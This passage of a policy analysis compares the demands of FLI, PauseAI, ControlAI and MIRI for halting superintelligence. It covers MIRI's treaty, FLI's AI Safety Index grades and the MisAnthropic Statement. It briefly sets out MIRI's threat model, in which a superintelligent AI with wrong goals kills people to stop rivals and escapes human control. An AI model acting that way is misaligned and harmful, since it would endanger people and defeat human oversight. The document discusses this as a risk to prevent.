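A few people with ordinary computers could look for a better training method or an entirely different approach to AI. MIRI admits that its treaty would fail if someone found an approach that needed far less compute. It hopes to prevent such a discovery through legal penalties and by staying in touch with the people most able to make it. It estimates that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 researchers in 2025, few enough to keep track of, but that millions of people had basic technical knowledge of AI.

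Limits on chips would also slow research, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If a treaty cut research compute to a tenth, progress would fall to 10^−0.45, or about 35%, of its previous rate. If AI agents also did ten times as much research labour as people had done before, progress would instead be about 26% faster than before the treaty.

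The draft's most serious weakness is now that it lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt development before AI could automate AI research, and they allowed continued use partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to that research. By November 2026 METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, but even that would be substantial. Governments adopting the treaty today would have to stop companies from training new models and also keep people from using existing ones for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues expected the second task to be much harder, since inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do. They had warned that verification could become impossible if governments waited too long.

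### Surveillance and the power of two governments

The treaty would have governments monitor some researchers' jobs, even though those researchers had committed no crime, and punish anyone who taught or published forbidden methods. It is uncertain whether US courts would uphold a ban on teaching and publishing. MIRI's main precedent is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb worked, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether that law violates free speech.

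Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it. This argument will persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

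Their reply also doesn't address the power of the Executive Council. Amendments take effect when the council agrees, so America and China could change the rules for every other member. A country that disliked a change could leave only by surrendering its chips. The council can admit more members but isn't required to.

### The risk of war

Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could attack it if force was necessary and proportionate. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to this.

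The paper's examples include the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, but the countries most able to build superintelligence do. The veto on inspections adds to the danger. If American intelligence suspected a Chinese military site and China blocked an inspection, the United States would have to choose between tolerating the site and punishing China on uncertain evidence. The paper also cites the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent. Five years later, the United States invaded the country over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

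Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against a threat this large whether or not a treaty mentions it. If the rules are explicit, governments know what would provoke an attack, and the attacker has to state publicly what would end it. That gives explicit rules an advantage over the informal deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they deter only governments that believe the threat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

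### Getting there in stages

MIRI did not think that either America or China was worried enough in 2025 to sign its draft treaty, so it sketched a gradual route. The two countries would first make joint declarations and track chips, then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The talks and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resemble parts of the early stages. The two governments have not agreed to notify each other of training runs, the first step that would give either side regular information about what the other was building.

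## How FLI's demands compare with those of PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI

MIRI's treaty goes further than FLI's statement because it would halt AI development well short of superintelligence. Two other groups also campaign for a halt. PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, two months after FLI's pause letter. ControlAI is a British non-profit that lobbies legislators.

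### What the other groups want

PauseAI kept FLI's GPT-4 threshold. Its detailed proposal (PauseAI, 2024) calls for a treaty, signed by every UN member, that would let developers train general AI more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve releases and large training runs. PauseAI suggests counting a training run as large if the model has at least a billion parameters, although a model of that size can work on a phone. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

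In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement because some readers thought it implied a short wait. The group has also changed its mind about countries acting alone. The 2024 proposal urged individual countries, above all the United States, to pause immediately. Two years later da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, insisted on a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

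PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes a second route to a pause that needs no treaty. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, so any one of these companies could halt the whole industry by stopping work. None of them has a commercial reason to do so, so PauseAI would also lobby the governments that have power over them.

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, which its campaign page *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". FLI instead defines superintelligence by performance at cognitive tasks, so a system that outperformed every human at every mental task but ran on one isolated computer would meet FLI's definition and perhaps not ControlAI's. ControlAI's definition is easy to explain to a voter but would be hard to use in a law, because there might be no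 clear proof that a system was more powerful than any nation until it had defeated one.

The campaign page has no condition for lifting the ban. ControlAI's earlier, more specific plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It also proposed banning AI systems that improve other AI systems and licensing the developers of other powerful models. ControlAI's current message is simpler and more urgent. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, its founder, Miotti (2026), argued against waiting for "another warning shot".

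MIRI's case for a halt is best known from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", humanity will go extinct. Scher and colleagues summarise the reasoning. An automated training process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can read the model's goals in those numbers or adjust them to give it different goals. A very capable system with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and people could not learn from the mistake and try again.

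| Question | FLI | PauseAI | ControlAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | Nobody by name, though only governments could impose a prohibition | All governments | National legislators and governments | All states, led by the United States and China |
| What is to stop? | Developing superintelligence | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
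| For how long? | No end date | No end date | No end date | No end date; potentially decades |
| What would end the restriction? | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Knowing how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | No stated condition | Solving alignment, as judged by the treaty's Executive Council |
| Who enforces it? | Not specified | An international agency | Governments, by unspecified means | National governments, with an international technical body |

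The FLI column describes the October 2025 statement. Its leaders have asked for other measures since, including licences and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

### Where the halt would start

Suppose a company plans to train a successor to its best model, a general assistant, using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and nobody expects it to be superintelligent. FLI's statement and ControlAI's campaign would let the company go ahead. PauseAI's proposal would require the company to guarantee the model's safety first, because the run is 30 times PauseAI's threshold. MIRI's treaty would forbid the run, because it is 300 times MIRI's limit.

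PauseAI's and MIRI's compute limits would treat some smaller models differently. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. This is four times MIRI's limit but less than half of PauseAI's. PauseAI would still restrict a similar run, but only because R1 is more capable than GPT-4. As developers get better models from the same compute, PauseAI's rule about abilities applies to more runs below its compute limit each year. It is also the hardest of the three rules to apply before training.

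MIRI wants to stop early because of recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, since such a system might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. A government that waited until superintelligence was close might notice too late. They admit that with an early halt, people would lose the benefits of better models, the United States would give up its technological lead, and the AI industry and financial markets would suffer.

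FLI's later starting point would restrict less AI development, but it works only if governments can recognise the last safe moment to stop. In autumn 2026 FLI's leaders moved closer to MIRI on this question by proposing a halt to recursive self-improvement. This would address the danger that worries MIRI most, while still letting companies train larger models as long as people, rather than AI systems, did the research. ControlAI had proposed something similar in *A Narrow Path*.

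### What would end it

FLI and PauseAI both combine a technical condition with a political one. FLI's political condition is that the public agrees to the development of superintelligence, while PauseAI's concerns who would control it afterwards. If voters in a referendum allowed a trusted company to build and run a superintelligence, the vote would meet FLI's political condition, but PauseAI would still object that no single company or country should control one.

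PauseAI also wants its restriction on training to become permanent if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. The ban in FLI's statement would then be permanent too, since scientists could not agree that superintelligence was safe, but FLI doesn't discuss that possibility in the statement.

PauseAI and MIRI disagree about how superintelligence should eventually be built. Scher and colleagues at MIRI suggest a single, globally monitored project. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* warns that development in one organisation would be easier to control but would create a single point of failure. For example, if that organisation misjudged a system's safety, no competitor or outside laboratory would have the expertise to notice. People who fear a race more than concentrated power will prefer a single project.

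### How likely is a catastrophe?

Yudkowsky and Soares take the most confident of the four positions in their book, expecting extinction from any superintelligence built in roughly the present way. The other groups don't attach a probability to their demands. ControlAI writes that superintelligence "could" cause extinction, cites experts who put the risk on a par with nuclear war, and thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. FLI includes extinction in a list of dangers that begins with economic obsolescence.

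The case for MIRI's treaty does not depend on the book's near-certainty about extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because governments already take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperforms humans at every task.

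This is a strong argument for drastic action on superintelligence, but it does not settle where a halt should start. Someone who accepts the 10% figure might still prefer FLI's line if they think that nearly all of the danger comes from superintelligence itself and that governments could see it coming. On that view, FLI's line avoids most of the danger and keeps the benefits of better models. The case for PauseAI's or MIRI's line depends on doubting that governments could stop in time.

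### Protest, lobbying and treaty drafts

PauseAI's main task is to show politicians that voters care. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026 where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They conclude that experts have already made a good enough case and that politicians lack a reason to act on it. PauseAI protests to show how large and serious its support is, and its volunteers also write to politicians and meet them.

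Protests have been small so far. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the turnout for a march past AI companies' London offices that month at about 300, a record for a protest devoted to the risks of AI. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers, although their camps had argued bitterly over FLI's pause letter. Perhaps half of the marchers had not come to demand a pause. A director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI. FLI has the same difficulty with its coalition.

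PauseAI also cites a US campaign in which its volunteers and others contacted senators about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. With a margin that wide, the senators probably had many other reasons to remove it, so the vote is weak evidence of PauseAI's influence.

ControlAI works more directly on legislators. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its campaign. The September letter asking Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill had a little over half as many British signatories as the campaign had British supporters, so some supporters may be reluctant to endorse a specific ban.

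ControlAI also pays popular video makers. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration had received 1.6 million. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a sponsored episode, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". FLI uses similar methods and had funded 30 media projects on AI safety in about a year.

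MIRI contributes the book and the technical work on verification. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt their treaty, and PauseAI and ControlAI are trying to build it. FLI does some of each kind of work except street protest, and it has far more money. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000, an amount FLI spent about every five days in 2025.

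### Shared campaigns and money

The four groups support one another publicly. ControlAI and PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, although its prohibition covers only superintelligence and PauseAI wants AI development to stop much earlier. FLI's Aguirre endorses ControlAI's campaign on the group's website. PauseAI's British branch and ControlAI planned a joint party in London to launch the book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's treaty paper begins from FLI's 2025 statement.

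FLI has also funded PauseAI, which announced the funding in September 2025 and began hiring for four paid positions. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, which has separate leadership. The grant was for promoting the message that developers should not build powerful AI before anyone can keep it safe.

These grants show that FLI wants more public pressure for a halt. PauseAI had been asking for a global pause for more than two years before it announced the funding, so the grants don't show that FLI chose its demand. PauseAI announced the funding and the removal of "temporary" in the same newsletter, a month before FLI published a demand with no end date. It attributed the change to readers' feedback and said its position was the same. The timing alone is poor evidence that FLI influenced PauseAI, but a small organisation that needs FLI's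 money may hesitate to criticise FLI in public.

MIRI is linked to FLI through Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,607,000 for MIRI from Tallinn's own money. Of this, $215,000 was an advance grant, and MIRI could receive the other $1,392,000 only if other people donated too. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were among Tallinn's advisers in that round. This looks like a conflict of interest, although their panel recommended just $46,000 for MIRI and a different panel recommended the rest.

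The Future of Life Institute maintains that donors don't influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who has a vote as a board member. Tallinn therefore helps to govern FLI and to fund MIRI, but this doesn't mean that he decides what either demands. The same funding round recommended slightly more for the AI Policy Institute, which has published a result unhelpful to campaigners for a ban. Its June 2026 survey found that support for a ban fell sharply when voters could choose safety standards instead.

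### Did FLI ask for too little?

Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because, as he wrote in TIME, it was "asking for too little to solve it". FLI's present demand has no time limit, which answers part of his objection. MIRI's researchers also argue against licensing, which FLI's leaders still favour. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so an agency would have no sound basis for approving a dangerous system. Aguirre could reply that the agency should then refuse the licence, which would have the same effect as a halt. The effects would differ if companies or politicians pressed the agency to grant it.

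The other complaint is that FLI's statement is vague. A politician who agrees with it still has to work out what to do. MIRI's treaty supplies the details that FLI left out. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand", and PauseAI's demand gives politicians the specific task of negotiating a treaty.

FLI wanted its statement to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a short, general sentence suits that purpose. Da Rui and Fournes explain why public support matters by comparing politicians who fear AI to fund managers. A fund manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps their clients, but one who loses money on an unusual bet does not. Politicians similarly risk more by speaking out alone, and each new signature makes it safer for the next person to sign.

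Broad wording makes those names easier to collect. An engineer at an AI company can sign a statement against superintelligence and keep working on the next model, but signing PauseAI's statement means asking for that work to stop. PauseAI's statement had just over 700 signatures in September 2025, and FLI's had 134,015 by the following June. Most of this gap could come from FLI's money, contacts and press coverage, so it is only weak evidence that the milder demand is more popular. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, was proud of the broad coalition behind the declaration. He told the Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

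### Do radical groups make FLI look moderate?

Campaigners often assume that radicals help moderates by making them look reasonable. Da Rui and Fournes list widening the range of acceptable opinion as one of the useful roles in a movement, but they offer no data on whether this works in AI campaigning.

Experiments on other causes provide some support for this. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. A radical agenda alone did not increase support.

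That finding counts against applying the idea to FLI. PauseAI and MIRI have more radical agendas than FLI, but their tactics are conventional. A PauseAI supporter describes the group's protests as "legal and non-disruptive" in *Explaining the Joke*, and MIRI writes papers. The closest thing to radical tactics was the hunger strikes of September 2025, when one man fasted outside Anthropic's offices and two others outside Google DeepMind's. PauseAI expressed respect for the strikers but had not organised the strikes. FLI published its statement the next month, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan still dismissed it as a "Stop AI" letter.

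The events of 2023 don't support the idea either. Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes on data centres a week after the date on FLI's letter, so the public had a more extreme position to compare it with. LeCun still likened FLI's six-month pause to the Ottoman suppression of printing. If Mowshowitz is right that opponents used the letter against people who had never wanted a pause, FLI was the radical group in that case, and its letter hurt the moderates.

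Moderates benefit only if the public can tell the groups apart, and opponents have good reason to lump them together. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers", a label critics apply to the whole AI safety movement. PauseAI refuses to ally with anyone it expects to encourage violence, because it fears being associated with violence.

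*Go Mobilize*, a historical study of the campaign against genetically modified crops, credits protesters with bringing about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s. This is evidence that protesters can win a pause themselves, but not that they make milder groups more attractive. A pollster could test whether PauseAI makes FLI more attractive by showing some voters FLI's demand alone and others both groups' demands, then comparing the support for FLI.

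## How relations with AI companies, allies and opponents changed

In January 2017 all three founders of DeepMind and several leaders of OpenAI attended FLI's Asilomar conference, and some of the companies' research chiefs signed the Asilomar principles. The guests included Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic. In November 2026 FLI's chair and its president signed a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

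### Grading the companies

AI company staff helped approve the Asilomar principles, but they have no say in the grades FLI now gives their employers. FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of its report card on leading AI developers. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, the harm AI is already causing and whistleblower protection.

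FLI collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and from a questionnaire completed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. Seven outside experts then graded every company in each area from A to F, each deciding how to weight the indicators. FLI averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and a D as 1.0. The table also includes scores from the previous summer's edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

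| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
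| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for keeping very capable AI under control. The reviewers called the attempts so far "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached stated danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark as saying the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

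Yet of the seven companies that FLI graded in both summers, only xAI scored lower in 2026. Those promises affect a small part of the index, so a company can drop one and still gain marks by testing its models more thoroughly or publishing more about them. The scores are also a poor guide for customers because, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out, they do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

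The reviewers are more clearly independent of the companies than of FLI's campaigns. Stuart Russell signed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. Sneha Revanur leads Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which wrote the 2023 licensing letter with FLI. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, later signed the statement against Anthropic. FLI keeps each reviewer's marks confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these three graded more harshly than the others.

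One of the indicators is whether a company has endorsed FLI's own statement on superintelligence. Suppose the reviewers gave equal weight to the six areas, and to the ten indicators in the area that includes this one. Full marks for endorsing the statement would then add

4.0 × 1/6 × 1/10 ≈ 0.07 points

to a company's score. Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B−, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+, so either could have gained a higher grade by agreeing with FLI. The reviewers chose their own weights, so the real effect may be smaller, but the index would be more convincing as a measure of safety without this indicator.

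By the time FLI published the index, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. FLI used the index to object that every offer depended on companies in several countries stopping at the same time, and that nobody had specified what would start or end a pause, or who would judge whether those conditions had been met. These are fair objections, though FLI's own statement doesn't specify who would decide when to lift the prohibition on superintelligence.

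### OpenAI's subpoena

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists FLI, Encode and the campaign group Ekō among them. The subpoenas arose from OpenAI's legal battle with Musk, who had sued to stop the company from moving away from its non-profit structure.

The recipients of OpenAI's subpoenas considered the demands far too broad and thought the company was trying to intimidate them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to him personally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

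OpenAI had a better reason to question FLI than most of the others, because Musk had been one of FLI's early donors. That could justify asking about Musk's money, but not a much wider search through a critic's files. FLI later gave Musk's company xAI an F in its index, which does not suggest that it works for him. The subpoena did not silence FLI, which published its call to prohibit superintelligence a week after NBC's report.

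FLI kept some friendly contact with the industry. Five companies answered its questionnaire in 2026, and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In September 2026, when Amodei and Altman proposed letting inspectors test their systems, FLI's Mark Brakel welcomed the idea as a first step.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Less than two months later, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

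CAIS had also organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that Altman and Amodei signed in May 2023. Like FLI, CAIS turned against companies whose leaders had once signed documents alongside safety campaigners.

Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek signed for FLI. Leaders of the other groups that campaign for a halt, PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI, also signed. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics and the Harvard law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe.

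Some of the signatories want the opposite of what FLI wants. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that Tegmark's name appears next to Guillaume Verdon's, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Both men could sign the statement because it does not call for a halt. The signatories agree to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they could do so because they think superintelligence is dangerous or because they think one cautious company should not control it. Their agreement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it adds little support for a prohibition.

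FLI had ranked Anthropic first in its own index four months earlier. The two judgements are compatible, since the best company in a dangerous industry may still be unsafe, and even Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety. The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and benefits from that reputation.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Its closest reply came in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks. Anthropic also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it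 should slow development or strengthen safeguards.

That policy is central to the dispute. According to CAIS, Anthropic removed its promises to pause unilaterally when it revised the policy in February 2026. FLI's reviewers agree that Anthropic weakened those promises and recommended that it restore them. But they found the same retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so this charge does not distinguish Anthropic from its rivals. The signatories also write that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is doubtful because journalists covered the change. One report, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who thought Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbot could do now.

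The evidence on lobbying is mixed. In October somebody leaked a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the response of Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He said the draft put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legal language and left out some things it would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so many state laws that he wasn't sure it was better than no new law.

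Some of Anthropic's decisions have cost it money, so they are hard to explain as branding alone. FLI's index records that the company gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic has also warned investors of "political backlash" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The warning is weaker evidence than the lost contract, because companies selling shares list every risk they can think of to guard against lawsuits.

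The deeper disagreement is over whether a company that fears a technology should build it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), MIRI's Nate Soares describes the companies' usual defence, that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't certain this is wrong, but he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force them to race, and that Amodei falls short of this. When an interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei first changed the subject, by Soares's account, then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

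Amodei could reply that he had called for slower development and proposed inspections that same month. FLI's leaders want Anthropic to go further and stop work on self-improvement.

### Who signed each demand

The table gives examples of each kind of signatory. An empty cell does not mean that nobody of that kind signed.

| | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Pro-Human declaration, 2026 |
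|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google | Musk, shortly before he announced xAI | Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | Mustafa Suleyman |
| Academics | Dan Weld, Patrick Lin, Roman Yampolskiy | Gary Marcus, Moshe Vardi, Andrew Barto | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Yoshua Bengio |
| Politicians and former officials | | | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Mary Robinson | Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
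| Unions | | | | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA |
| Religious leaders and groups | | | Two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope | The G20 Interfaith Forum |
| Entertainers | | | Stephen Fry | Members of SAG-AFTRA, through their union |

Company leaders stopped supporting the demands as these came into greater conflict with their companies' work. Hassabis could sign the Asilomar principles without changing any project at DeepMind. Signing the 2025 statement would have meant asking governments to forbid something his company was trying to build. Ordinary employees can sign more easily because they don't speak for their employers, and some did.

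Musk signed the Asilomar Principles in 2017 and the pause letter in 2023, but not the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, when he was running his own AI company. Yann LeCun signed the 2015 letter on research priorities but opposed the 2023 pause as premature. His opposition to the pause doesn't show that he had changed his mind about the 2015 letter.

Bengio is the clearest example of an ally who stayed with FLI. He signed the research letter in 2015, advised FLI on the pause letter in 2023, and signed both the statement on superintelligence and the declaration. Yampolskiy, who had thought the Asilomar principles too cautious about how capable AI might become, signed the statement against Anthropic nine years later.

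Mowshowitz had declined to sign the pause letter but signed the 2025 statement. Most of the politicians, unions and religious groups had no earlier position to abandon. They joined once FLI asked for government action and, in 2026, included jobs, children and human dignity in its demands.

The changes left FLI with more political support and less influence inside the companies. In 2017 a signatory such as Hassabis could have changed how a leading laboratory worked. Bannon and Rice can't do that, but they know how to pressure a government.

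### Attacks on money and motives

In October 2025 White House officials were already accusing people who warned about AI of acting in bad faith, and Anthropic was their main target. The adviser David Sacks alleged that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him as blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". A year later, Tegmark and Aguirre also accused Anthropic of self-serving lobbying, but CAIS, which published their statement, complained that the company had tried to weaken safety bills.

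On 21 October 2025, the day before FLI launched its call for a prohibition, Amodei published a conciliatory answer to the White House, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about putting AI to helpful uses.

At that time, critics in the White House still argued with FLI over substance. Sriram Krishnan dismissed FLI's statement, but Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 140 trying to hold the line* that Krishnan had at least asked some of the right questions about it. By September 2026, the tone was much rougher. After Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most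 good, and many people in AI safety belong to it. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

According to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), the main accusation is that people who warn about AI are running a paid influence campaign. Its alleged purpose, depending on the version, is to promote left-wing or globalist politics or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

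Part of this is true of FLI. It spends millions of dollars a year on publicity and also pays for other campaigners' work. It says its endowment came from a single donor, so its budget doesn't show broad public support. But the alleged purposes fit FLI badly. It accepts no money from AI companies, OpenAI has subpoenaed it, and its leaders signed a statement against Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading. Bannon and Glenn Beck would also be unlikely partners in a left-wing campaign. FLI's warnings could still be true even though it pays to spread them.

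Johnston makes the same accusation against the people who made it. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or campaign groups linked to the AI industry, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action.

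Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest spread the attacks widely, but not that anyone coordinated them. Both sides were reacting to the same news, so posts would probably have risen suddenly even without a plan. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think talk of AI's dangers is advertising for AI companies. Johnston is a party to the dispute himself. A Tyler Johnston who heads the Midas Project, a non-profit, signed the statement against Anthropic, and he appears to be the same person.

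### What confrontation can cost

Researchers who study the newest models often need a company's permission. METR, for example, could study Anthropic's internal data in 2026 only because Anthropic agreed. An organisation that depends on such permission has a reason not to sign a public attack on the company, even if it fully agrees with the criticism.

Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has claimed that some groups were afraid to sign against Anthropic. This is plausible, but he has an interest in the claim because it would explain why his statement lacked certain names. Some could also have declined to sign because they disagreed. Mowshowitz, for example, considers Anthropic's safety culture inadequate but relatively strong. Someone with that view might not want to help Anthropic's less careful competitors by calling it unsafe just as it was selling shares.

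FLI risks less than METR does because it has its own money and can continue without seeing unreleased models, since its demands rest on public evidence and on arguments about future systems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still completed its questionnaire, despite FLI's call to prohibit what they were building. The next edition of the index will show whether Anthropic continues to cooperate. If it doesn't, FLI will know less about the company's whistleblowing rules and internal use of its models, two of the subjects on which it asks companies for unpublished information.

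### The November 2026 elections

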